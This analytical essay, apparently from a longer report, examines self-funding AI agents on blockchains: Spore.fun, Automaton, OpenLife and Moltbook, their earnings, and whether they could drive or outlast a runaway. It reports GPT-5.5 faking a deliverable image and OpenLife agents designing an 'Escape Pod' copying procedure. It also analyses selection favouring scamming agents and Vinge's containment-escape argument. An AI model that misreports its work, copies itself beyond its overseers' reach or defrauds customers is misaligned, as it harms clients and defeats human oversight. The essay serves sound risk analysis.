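People were involved at nearly every stage of the project, although its motto was that only AI may create AI. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) notes that the holders of a parent agent's coin voted on the character and purpose of its children. Buyers decided which agents could breed. The developers had a kill switch, and X could suspend any account. X also required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer tools.

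Hu and Rong conclude that Spore.fun did not show open-ended evolution, and five generations would have been too few to show it. They also found that waves of hype influenced an agent's success more than anything in its code. Selection therefore had little to act on, and even perfect selection would have produced agents that were better at selling memecoins.

### Automaton

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced Conway Research's Automaton, a program anyone can download, as "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports that he presented it as the birth of superintelligent life, and that Buterin objected.

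A person starts an Automaton by running a setup program that asks for a name, the creator's address and a first instruction. The software generates a wallet, and the agent then repeatedly decides what to do, acts and checks the result. It can rent servers, register web domains, edit its own code while running, and start a child agent by funding a new wallet and writing the child's first instruction. It can't edit its basic rules, which forbid harm, spam and fraud even if the alternative is to stop running. The creator can inspect every change the agent makes to itself and can top up its balance with a single command.

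Conway Research describes four tiers of behaviour that depend on the agent's balance. An agent with plenty of credit uses one of the best models. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and acts less often. If credit falls further, it cuts back to the bare minimum while it looks for income, and at zero it stops. This saves money, but it also makes the agent less capable just when it most needs a good idea. If its customers care about quality, a bad week could easily lead to worse work, which would reduce its income further.

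According to one account of Conway Research's launch, more than 18,000 agents registered within a few days. Registration is poor evidence that an agent is running, let alone earning. Automatons register under the ERC-8004 identity standard. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all 173,473 registrations under that standard on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Most were placeholders. On Base, the blockchain that Automatons use, 15 per cent had a valid description listing at least one service, compared with 3 per cent on Ethereum and 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain. The study covers every kind of agent and doesn't give a separate figure for Automatons, but there is no obvious reason why their registrations would be much better.

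The same registry is the closest thing to a census of newer agents, which appear to be much less varied than their total implies. Xiong and colleagues found usable descriptions for 98,702 agents, but only 14,530 of those descriptions were distinct. About two-thirds of the described agents advertised trading or other financial services, mostly because two templates covered 85 per cent of those on BNB Smart Chain.

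About 730 of the registry's reviews on Base record an agent's "revenues", with a median of around 1,660, presumably in dollars. These figures can't be trusted, because nothing ties a review to a real payment and faking a reputation on Base typically costs about a quarter of a cent. Xiong and colleagues flagged 90.6 per cent of the reviewers there as coordinated fake accounts.

TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises a 19 February interview in which Wen said that thousands of Automatons were running and upgrading themselves. He said he was buying server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He was vague about which agents made money, explaining that a profitable agent, like a human trader, wouldn't advertise its method. That may be true, but outsiders couldn't tell such an agent from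 an unprofitable one. He also expected most agents to fail and a few to do very well.

One agent did describe its finances, if its signature is genuine. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post by Tiphis, an Automaton-style agent called Fortune Cat reports on more than 230 hours on Conway's servers. It had $7.61 of credit left and had started 371 short-lived worker agents, all of which had since stopped. The post has a section on ways of earning that "actually work" but gives no amounts, and it ends by asking readers for tips.

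There is decent evidence that people launched thousands of Automatons, and that some edited their own code and started other agents. There is no public evidence that any of them covered its costs from sales. Blockchain payments are public, so anyone who wanted to prove otherwise could publish a wallet address and a matching list of bills.

### OpenLife

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is a more ambitious project than Masumori and Ikegami's earlier one, and is much more fully documented. Its six language-model agents had persistent memories, access to the open internet and a budget, and ran for about twelve weeks from late March. None had an assigned task. Each call to a model cost money, and an agent that ran out of money would stop.

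The agents used language models from several companies and ran at regular intervals. The models retained no information between runs, so each agent wrote files about who it was and how it should act, and read them at the start of the next run. Background programs sorted its experiences into a network of linked statements, suggested things to do and recorded which actions had worked. An agent could therefore change its own behaviour without any change to the underlying model.

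At first, the agents woke every five minutes, even at night, and spent most of their daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

The researchers originally planned for the agents to live on a starting balance of $600 until they could support themselves, but none earned enough before the money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, on day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that an agent named sami had compiled and put on sale. This is the clearest case so far of an agent earning money by making something without anybody telling it to.

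Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. Websites are designed for human users, and agents can't easily get past their phone number checks and puzzles. The agents were also much worse at finding work that would keep them running than at doing assigned work. The second reason is more worrying for self-funding AI because friendlier websites wouldn't fix it. But the researchers improved the agents' system for planning their own work during the run, and they think separating the choice of goals from the work itself would help further.

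The agents became more active over time. The share of spontaneous messages, defined as those sent when nobody had written in the previous fifteen minutes, rose steeply from late April. But the researchers also rewrote the agents' instructions in late April. The original text told each agent that it was an assistant with no goals of its own and that it should not pursue self-preservation, copying, resources or power. The researchers deleted this and told the agents that they were artificial life. They admit that they can't separate the effect of this change from behaviour that arose by itself. Lifelike behaviour after the change is mainly evidence that the agents follow instructions.

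Each agent's self-directed writing also became easier to tell apart from the others'. The agents had used different models from the start, yet their writing hardly differed in early April, so the models can't entirely explain the change. The agents remained nearly indistinguishable in conversation with one another.

None of the agents copied itself, but they designed an "Escape Pod" procedure in which the group would confirm that an agent's host had failed before allowing an encrypted copy of the agent to move elsewhere. An agent called liv accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. Afterwards, the agents began to record how much they trusted each contact.

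People created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and oversaw code changes, some of which the agents had asked for. People also supplied nearly all the money and could stop any agent. The researchers saw no agent try to get around these controls or seize resources. Deleting the instruction against seeking power did not produce any obvious power-seeking, which is mildly reassuring, but six closely watched agents are too few to say much about safety in general.

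### Moltbook

Moltbook became far more famous than any of these projects, although its agents didn't fund themselves. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026 as a social network where only AI agents may post. Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) point out in *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype* that an agent could join only after a person gave it access. The agents' owners also paid for the models.

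Within days the site was full of posts about a new religion, the end of the human age and the need for channels that people couldn't read. Elon Musk said it marked the "very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Fortune (2026) reported both remarks and that Karpathy later called the site a "dumpster fire".

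People wrote some of the most striking posts. Business Today (2026) reported that MIT Technology Review had found that the post Karpathy shared, in which an agent seemed to complain about performing for human observers, came from a person pretending to be a bot. The researcher Ning Li traced six viral phenomena on the site and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent, according to results quoted in Complex. Three came from accounts that posted at the irregular times typical of human intervention, one came from an account with a mixed pattern, and two came from accounts with too few posts to classify.

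BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* reports that a security flaw in Moltbook let people post as any agent. It also gives totals of 2.8 million agents and nearly 1.5 million posts, or about one post for every two agents. Earlier, when the site claimed 1.6 to 1.7 million agents, Particle.news' *Moltbook’s AI-Only Spectacle Unravels* put the number of people behind them at about 17,000, or nearly 100 agents per person.

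Some of the conversation on Moltbook was surely automatic, and a network of that size was new. But language models are trained on a lot of science fiction and forum arguments, so a forum full of them was likely to produce talk of revolution. None of the posts Musk and Karpathy reacted to was evidence that the agents were becoming more capable, as an intelligence explosion would require. Moltbook looks a little more like Vinge's scenario of a network that "wakes up", but nobody has pointed to a problem that it solved.

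### What an agent could earn by working

Very little of the money in these cases came from selling something.

| | From sales | From speculation | From backers and owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating contract | Pictures, for test currency | None | The team's work and website |
| Truth Terminal | None reported | A coin valued at about $1 billion | $50,000 from one investor |
| Spore.fun | None reported | $114,072 in the survivor's wallet | Developers' repairs |
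| Automaton | No figures published | No figures published | Creators' deposits, Wen's server credits |
| OpenLife | $5 | None reported | $600, then $15 a day |
| Moltbook | None reported | None reported | Owners paid the agents' costs |

Speculation has been far more profitable. If the Spore.fun survivor could have turned its balance into cash at full value, it could have paid OpenLife's daily allowance for more than twenty years. In the terms of Qu and colleagues, such an agent covers its costs, and it can pay for its server with money from any source. But all thirteen of its descendants died in the same market. Traders lose interest quickly, and most of one trader's gains on a memecoin are another's losses. The agent also has no reason to get better at anything except attracting attention.

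Income from work would be a more reliable basis, and the *Remote Labor Index* is a rough test of whether agents could earn it. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from 240 real projects that freelancers had completed on the website Upwork, including product designs, animations, floor plans, data analysis and web applications. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs reports a median price of $200 per project and an average of $632.60. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours.

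When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 leads Scale Labs' current list with 21.25 per cent, about one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which has 20.83 per cent. Part of the rise comes from better tools and larger budgets. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents in later tests had up to 24 hours per project, more than thirty professional programs and a second agent to criticise the work. The spending limit rose from $30 a project to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

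These figures give a rough idea of whether an agent could support itself through freelance work. At a success rate of 21.25 per cent, it needs about 4.7 attempts per accepted project. If each attempt costs $50, an accepted project costs about $235, so the agent loses money at the median price of $200 but makes a good profit at the average price. If each attempt costs $150, an accepted project costs about $706, and the agent loses money at either price. These costs per attempt are upper limits, so real costs may be lower, and an agent that could tell in advance which projects suited it would do much better. A year earlier, at a success rate of 2.5 per cent and $30 an attempt, each accepted project would have cost up to $1,200, so an agent's prospects of supporting itself through honest work have improved from hopeless to borderline.

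An agent would also need to know when its work was good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety reports that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. It built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, and for two newer models the judge accepted between two and three times as many projects as people did. In one case, GPT-5.5 was asked to produce a 3D model and a realistic picture of a bathroom. It delivered a crude model and used an image generator to fake the picture. A client who opened both files would probably want a refund and might not hire that agent again.

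The index also excludes work that involves dealing with clients, the part of the job that OpenLife's agents found hardest, and every agent starts with a clear brief and all the files it needs. For this reason, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a freelance job from end to end. A self-funding agent would have to find the client, agree a price, work out what the client wanted and get paid. It would also have to compete with the client's own AI subscription, which can run the same model without the agent's markup.

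## Whether agents on blockchains could start or speed a runaway

Self-funding agents could multiply very quickly without any of them becoming more capable. To cause an intelligence explosion, they would have to improve the models they run on, which would cost much more than copying themselves. Whether they could do that depends largely on money.

### How the population grows, and where it stops

Under Qu and colleagues' two conditions, an agent supports itself if it can expect to earn at least what it spends, and its lineage persists if new copies start up faster than hosts, platforms or authorities remove old ones. Qu and colleagues think one profitable niche, or occasional profitable work, would be enough for an agent to support itself.

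Suppose an agent earns $30 a day, spends $24 and needs $60 to set up a copy of itself. These figures are made up, but the earnings and spending are close to reported amounts. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's claim that an agent earned about $200 in a week, or roughly $29 a day, by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite the AI company MiniMax, which put the running cost of one of its models at about a dollar an hour, or $24 a day. The reported figures are self-reported and concern different systems, so they don't show that any agent makes a profit.

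The agent saves $6 a day and can fund a copy after 10 days. If every copy does as well, there are 2 agents after 10 days, 64 after 60 and 1,024 after 100. Suppose customers pay $30,000 a day in total. Once there are more than 1,000 agents, each earns less than $30 a day and takes longer to save for a copy. Growth stops shortly after day 100, at 30,000/24 = 1,250 agents, because each then earns only the $24 a day it spends. If too many agents copy themselves at once, the population exceeds this limit and some go bankrupt.

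Removing agents may have less effect than expected. Suppose hosts shut down 5 per cent of the agents every day, and the survivors inherit their savings. Replacing the losses costs $3 a day for each agent still running, so each has to bring in $27, and the market supports 1,111 of them, only slightly fewer than it would without the shutdowns. But replacing 10 per cent a day costs $6 per agent, which is the whole surplus, and at any higher rate the lineage dies out.

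Over the hundred days the population grows a thousandfold, yet the last agent has the same model, tools and abilities as the first. People who forecast a software explosion count copies of AI researchers because a thousand agents can do a thousand times as much work. However, the agents in this population sell blog posts rather than do research.

### What the agents would have to add

A growing population of agents will become more capable only if the agents spend part of their income on research that improves their models. Agents running the improved models then have to earn enough to pay for the next improvement, which will probably cost more.

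At 1,250 agents, competition has used up the surplus, leaving nothing to spend. At best, a cooperative lineage could stop copying at 1,000 agents, which would together save $6,000 a day, or about $2.2 million a year.

That kind of restraint is hard to keep up. Suppose agents in one lineage each put half of their $6 into research, while those in a rival lineage put everything into copies. After 100 days there are 32 researchers and 1,024 copiers. The research would have to bring returns within weeks to make up the difference, and if the copiers could adopt the researchers' discoveries, they would still keep their lead. Companies handle this problem with patents, secrecy and managers who set a research budget. A lineage could imitate them by sharing a wallet, but then anyone with the key could empty it.

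Some research would pay for itself quickly. If the thousand agents spent $60,000, or ten days' savings, on a change that cut everyone's costs by 10 per cent, they would save another $2,400 a day and recover the money in 25 days. But even if the agents cost nothing to run, they couldn't save more than the $30,000 a day that their customers pay. The research budget can keep growing only if better models bring in new customers or better-paid work.

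### The laboratories' budgets

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate it would spend close to $40 billion a year, about 18,000 times what the thousand agents save. The figure includes the cost of serving customers, but if only a tenth went to research, that would still be about 1,800 times what the agents save. The $114,072 in the wallet of the last surviving Spore.fun agent would have covered Anthropic's spending for about a minute and a half.

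One researcher at a laboratory can outspend the whole population of agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up as much as $23,000 a day in charges for coding agents, nearly four times what the thousand agents save. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) finds that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. The self-funding agents in the example double faster, but only until they run out of customers.

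They would also pay more for the same chips. In the third quarter Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, and it mainly blamed computing bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that the company has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. An agent that rents by the day and has no legal identity probably can't sign the multi-year contracts that let Anthropic avoid the higher prices.

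Still, $30,000 a day is a tiny market, and a defender of the network route could fairly ask what would happen in a larger one. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) extrapolate from recent months to put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $105 billion a year. If self-funding agents earned 1 per cent as much and saved a fifth of it, as in the example, they would have $210 million a year. That would be a serious research budget, about half of what Anthropic spent on computing in 2023. The agents are nowhere near it, though, since their best-documented sale so far is the $5 book of essays by an OpenLife agent.

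The agents would also pay part of their earnings to AI companies for model calls. The agent that sells market reports spends 60 per cent of its revenue on these calls. If self-funding agents became common, their largest contribution to a runaway might be the money they paid to the laboratories where it was happening.

### Cheaper ways to improve

An agent can get better at its job without training a leading model. The cheapest way is to rewrite its prompts and tools, which costs a few model calls. These changes can make a real difference, and better tools explain part of AI's recent progress on freelance projects.

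An agent that rents a server and runs its own model would gain a lot from cheaper *inference* (running a trained model to get answers). However, Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, though they did well at monitoring training runs. OpenAI's inference software is probably harder to improve than a small agent's, but OpenAI's agents also have better models and more computing power. In any case, prompts and tools mostly bring out abilities that the model already has.

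Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it a little further on chosen examples. It usually requires an *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download. *SeedFlood* (2026) presents a method for fine-tuning across many separate computers. Runs in its main experiments took about 8 to 240 chip-hours. If a chip rents for a dollar an hour, one agent in the example could save enough for the cheapest run in two days and for the most expensive in 40. But the main models had fewer than two billion weights, and the researchers simulated the separate computers on a few chips in a server. Fine-tuning a commercially useful model would probably cost much more.

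The abilities an agent gets free with an open-weight model may matter more than any it could add. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The company that trained the model had already paid for most of that ability. Agents that adopt a better open model did not cause the improvement and can't make the next one come sooner.

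A group that pools its resources can train a new model from scratch. In August 2026 the Marin project, which began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active at a time. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) thanks a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife for the computing. The run uses 11 Nvidia systems for about three months, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Each system has 72 chips, so at an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour the computing would cost about $7 million. The thousand agents would need three years to save that much. A population ten times as large, with enough customers to support it, could save it in under four months.

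So self-funding agents could afford a run like this, but the project also needed experienced researchers. Before the main run, the team trained four smaller models, noticed a warning sign in how their weights were changing, and adjusted the method so that the large model would not fail in the same way. Agents would have to hire researchers who could do this work or do it themselves.

### Training over the internet

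Distributed training uses many separately owned computers instead of one data centre, so it suits a network better than any other way of building a model. Bandwidth is the main difficulty, because the computers must keep combining what each has learned. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of 671 billion weights in the ordinary way over home connections would take 5,000 years. Developers get round this by letting each participant train alone for a while and then send a heavily compressed update.

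In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used a blockchain called Bittensor to coordinate and reward strangers who helped train a model with 72 billion weights. Each participant took 30 training steps alone, compressed the resulting update more than 146-fold and uploaded it. A program called a validator then tested whether updates from a sample of participants improved the model's text predictions. It gave a negative score to anyone whose update helped more with random text than with their own share of the training text, since that person had probably copied someone else's work. The finished model did about as well on standard tests as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023.

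This is the clearest case of a blockchain helping people build a model. Still, not everyone could take part, because participants needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. At one point too few people took part, and the team had to extend the training schedule.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights on much weaker machines by splitting it into seven stages, so that each machine had to hold only one. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics chips, and these joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system got 63 per cent as much training out of each unit of computing as a conventional data centre. No participant ever had the whole model, so a network could sell access to a model that no member could take and sell alone. This would give self-funding agents a product of their own.

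The next table compares these runs with Marin's. Developers measure training text in tokens, which here are words or parts of words. The first two totals are based on the usual assumption of six calculations per weight per token.

| Model | Active weights | Tokens | Calculations | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (the Agora run) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips |
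| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Strangers with eight or more data-centre chips each |
| Marin | 23 billion | 18.75 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 systems, paid for by a gift |

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest AI training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train leading models such as Grok 4. The computing used in internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for leading models, so internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely to happen within the decade, mainly because distributed projects will struggle to gather enough chips. Covenant-72B, which its developers called the largest such run in March 2026, was still within the range Epoch AI had given for the earlier runs.

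Spreading the work out also wastes computing. In one common method, splitting the work among eight participants instead of one has the same effect as losing a third of the computing. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same result. Allen and colleagues complain that advocates of decentralised AI have mostly shown that it is feasible, and ask for direct comparisons of cost.

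Both runs had some central control. Pluralis Research, the company Avraham and his colleagues work for, ran the service that admitted new machines to their run, and the participants in Covenant-72B exchanged their updates through storage rented from Cloudflare.

### What selection by revenue favours

Even a cheap improvement spreads through a population only if it helps agents to make more copies. Suppose the agent that earns $30 a day has four variants, again with made-up figures:

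| Variant | Earns per day | Spends per day | Saves per day | Days to fund a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $30 | $24 | $6 | 10 |
| Uses a more intelligent model | $36 | $32 | $4 | 15 |
| Uses a cheaper model | $28 | $16 | $12 | 5 |
| Has a large following | $40 | $24 | $16 | 3.8 |
| Defrauds its customers | $60 | $24 | $36 | 1.7 |

The more intelligent agent does better work but multiplies most slowly, because its model costs more than the extra income it brings. If better work let this agent earn $60 a day, however, it could fund a copy in about two days and would multiply faster than every honest rival.

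More intelligent agents are most likely to outcompete others where customers can check the work and refuse to pay for failures, as on freelance projects. But the fastest way for an agent to become more intelligent is to switch to a laboratory's newest model. Selection would then favour agents that are good at choosing which model to buy. Doing AI research would give an agent an advantage only if its discoveries cost less than the laboratories' and it could keep them from its rivals.

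Popularity has had the most influence so far. One of Spore.fun's developers told Hu and Rong that the market was "so hot" that speculators put large sums into Adam's and Eve's coins almost as soon as they went on sale. Neither agent had had much chance to show what it could do by then, so buyers can hardly have been paying for their abilities.

Fraud is the most worrying possibility. If hosts remove the fraudulent agent after five days, it has already paid for three copies, whereas the original honest agent has not yet paid for one. A high takedown rate therefore doesn't protect honest agents if fraud pays well enough. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent could keep refining its scams based on what works, whereas traditional malware mostly stays as written. They expect good safety training to make such behaviour less likely but not to prevent it. Selection would probably weaken that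 effect, because agents whose models write scams would earn income that agents whose models refuse would not.

Theft could also get agents past the limits on their budgets, because it doesn't require customers. The $50 million that an attacker took from TheDAO in 2016 is about what the thousand agents would save in 23 years. If a small population of agents ever acquired the money for serious AI research, theft would be one of the likelier ways, but it would also give exchanges, hosts and police a strong reason to look for them.

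### The network compared with a laboratory

Blockchains remove some obstacles for agents. An agent can open an account without registering, and it does not need a fixed sponsor to keep paying its bills. If its server disappears, a copy with the account's key can keep using the same money. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, though other blockchains have had several. Open markets also let agents buy computing from strangers, and in the Covenant-72B run, strangers combined their computing to train a model.

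Some of the same properties hinder self-improvement. People trust a smart contract because nobody can easily change it, but a self-improving program has to keep changing, so the parts that improve would have to run on ordinary servers. The language model already runs there because computing on a blockchain costs too much, and in most cases an outside company made the model. Blockchain payments are also irreversible, so an agent that is tricked into sending money can't ask a bank to return it.

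A laboratory already has what the agents would need to buy: its best models, chips to run experiments on, years of past results and researchers who can judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Its feedback loop is also shorter, because a better model can start work on its successor at once, without finding a customer first.

Laboratories are also pursuing this loop deliberately. OpenAI reported in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement, and notes the company's claim that without such improvement it will lose to its rivals. A company selling shares has reasons to make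 such a plan sound achievable, but Anthropic's spending on computing suggests that it intends to carry the plan out.

Qu and colleagues answer sceptics by arguing that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't rule them out, and that even a few could have a large effect, citing early malware as a precedent. This is a good answer to doubts about lasting damage, but not to doubts about a runaway, because a feedback loop in AI research depends on how much computing power the agents can gather, and a few agents can't gather much.

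### Bitcoin as a reply

Bitcoin is the best reason to take the network route seriously. Its miners get most of their income in newly issued coins, which have value because other people want to own them. That income has led them to accumulate about $30 billion of equipment with nobody in charge. Epoch AI calculates that this sum would roughly pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could have trained a leading model at the end of 2025. A blockchain that issued coins in return for AI training could therefore raise far more money than its agents earn from customers.

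Such a training network would be harder to run than Bitcoin, though. Any computer can check a miner's work almost instantly, but checking a training update means running the model on sample text. The money needed also keeps rising. Anthropic now spends more each year than the total value of Bitcoin's equipment, which is the result of more than fifteen years of mining. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The network would also consist mainly of chip owners, who might leave when the price of the coin fell. Ownerless agents could join, but the network wouldn't need them.

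A runaway could also begin in a laboratory and spread to the network. If a company released a model that could do AI research by itself, or a thief published one, self-funding agents would get an automated researcher without paying to train it. Running it would probably get cheaper quickly. Stewart (2026), in the October *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology, and that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. But the laboratory would have had the same researcher first, with thousands of times as much computing power, and would also benefit from lower prices.

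The network could take the lead only if it kept going while the laboratories stopped or slowed down. Epoch AI points out that rules that rely on monitoring large data centres may not reach a training run spread over thousands of small ones. If the leading laboratories had stopped scaling up in December 2025, internet training growing 20-fold a year would have closed the thousandfold gap in about two years and four months. Epoch AI thinks growth at that rate could last three to six years.

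## Whether the transition could be stopped or reversed

A change is irreversible when nobody who wants the earlier state back can restore it without sacrificing more than they are willing to. Whether a change can be reversed has little to do with how fast it happens. Farming spread over thousands of years, but giving it up would have meant mass starvation, because it came to feed far more people than hunting and gathering could. By contrast, in the "flash crash" of May 2010, an index of leading American shares was down about 9 per cent at its lowest, but recovered most of the loss within an hour.

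The spread of ownerless agents could become irreversible because people can't find and stop them all, or because people come to depend on them. If ten thousand shops bought their bookkeeping from such agents, a government might know how to shut the agents down and still decide not to. Slow growth could make this more likely by giving shops time to let their human bookkeepers go. Stopping an agent is also easier than reversing what it has done, since a host that switches off a fraudulent agent doesn't return anyone's money.

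### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids an advance only makes sure that somebody else gets it first. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

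Vinge also doubted that people could contain a superhuman machine. It would be like a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly, with almost two years to plan an escape for each minute of the jailers' time. People could instead build rules into the machine, but he thought that any rules strict enough to work would make it less able than an unrestricted machine, which competition would then favour.

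The argument from competition depends on how many others could build a dangerous system. If five companies could build one and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five hold back is 59 per cent. With a hundred companies, it is about 0.003 per cent. Only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs today, so the five-company case is closer to the present situation, though falling costs will add competitors. Real decisions also aren't independent, because a law that binds every company makes them all more likely to hold back, while fear of a rival makes them all less likely to.

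Dario Amodei accepts part of Vinge's reasoning. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that one company breaking ranks could endanger the public, even if most others behaved safely. Amodei concludes that the rules must be compulsory, whereas Vinge concluded that they would fail. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, which would reduce the number of possible defectors. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He therefore agrees with Vinge that development can't be halted, but disagrees with him about whether it can be slowed.

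In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei, rejects the idea of inevitability altogether. He argues that new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation changes where that is. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer even though companies were making good profits from them, which shows that a profitable technology can be given up. This is weaker evidence about AI, because manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, and nobody has a safe substitute that offers the same advantages as superhuman AI.

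Vinge's view also contains a tension. He thought a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool. If so, the country that built one first would not gain the advantage that was supposed to make the race irresistible, and a government that understood this would have a selfish reason to stop before building one. Vinge could reply that nobody knows where to stop, because each step before the last one does bring an advantage.

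Companies have recently slowed down by choice. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January. These short delays by companies near the front show that competition doesn't rule out all restraint, but not that companies would still hold back if a rival were catching up. Vinge compared the singularity to an avalanche that people set off, and thought they could influence how it began, even if they couldn't tell which actions would help.

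### How Ethereum reversed a theft

*Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?* (Hu, 2025) describes AI on decentralised networks as "unstoppable in the wild" and compares its resilience to that of a spreading virus. A blockchain is hard for any single party to change, but the people running the network's computers can change it if enough of them agree, because the record is whatever they accept. Ethereum's users did this in 2016, after the theft from the investment fund TheDAO.

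*CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016) announced the attack on 17 June while it was still going on. The attacker had found a way to make the fund pay out repeatedly within one transaction. If a contract owes somebody 100 coins and pays before it reduces their balance to zero, a program that requests another withdrawal as it receives the payment gets another 100, and thirty rounds bring in 3,000. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, which bad.technology's *The DAO Hack* values at $60 million. Lower estimates, such as $50 million, probably reflect ether's rapidly changing price.

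The attacker couldn't spend the money straight away because it had gone into a "child" fund whose rules delayed withdrawals. This gave everyone else time to debate what to do. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, did not claim the power to decide. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that no single body could make the decision, and turned to the community. Developers wrote new software, and the operators of Ethereum's computers chose whether to install it.

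The change took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the attack. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85 per cent of miners had moved to the new version. The change transferred about 12 million ether to a contract that paid refunds. This was much more than the attacker took, because it included money that friendly programmers had moved out of the fund to protect it.

In the story of Zoe, people think a rollback of the blockchain is impossible. Ethereum's users reversed the effects of a theft without one, by using a fork. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) explains that the fork moved the balances of a list of accounts and left the network's general rules alone. The blocks that recorded the theft stayed in place, as did every unrelated payment made since.

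Fortune (2016) reported that opponents of reversing the theft saw conflicts of interest and a betrayal of the principle that "code is law". Their branch became Ethereum Classic, where the theft was not reversed. Ethereum Classic's declaration of independence accuses the developers of violating the permanence of the record and of leaving out a safeguard against copying payments from one branch to the other, which cost exchanges and thousands of users money. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) said the foundation would put its resources into the new branch, citing among other things a poll weighted by ether holdings. He had no objection to others running the old branch.

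Hu and Fangting mention the fork as a sign of how hard it is to stop anything on a blockchain, since halting one contract took a disputed change to the whole network. They are right that it was hard, but the fork also shows that stopping a contract is possible, and the people who made the change thought it was worth the effort.

A fork would be much harder to use against a population of agents. TheDAO had raised about 14 per cent of all the ether in existence, and the stolen part was in a known account. A thousand agents with a few hundred dollars each would hardly justify splitting a network. Much of the money they had earned would already have gone to their hosts and suppliers, who might have done nothing wrong. A fork also changes only the blockchain's record, so it could take an agent's savings, but the agent's language model could keep running on a rented server.

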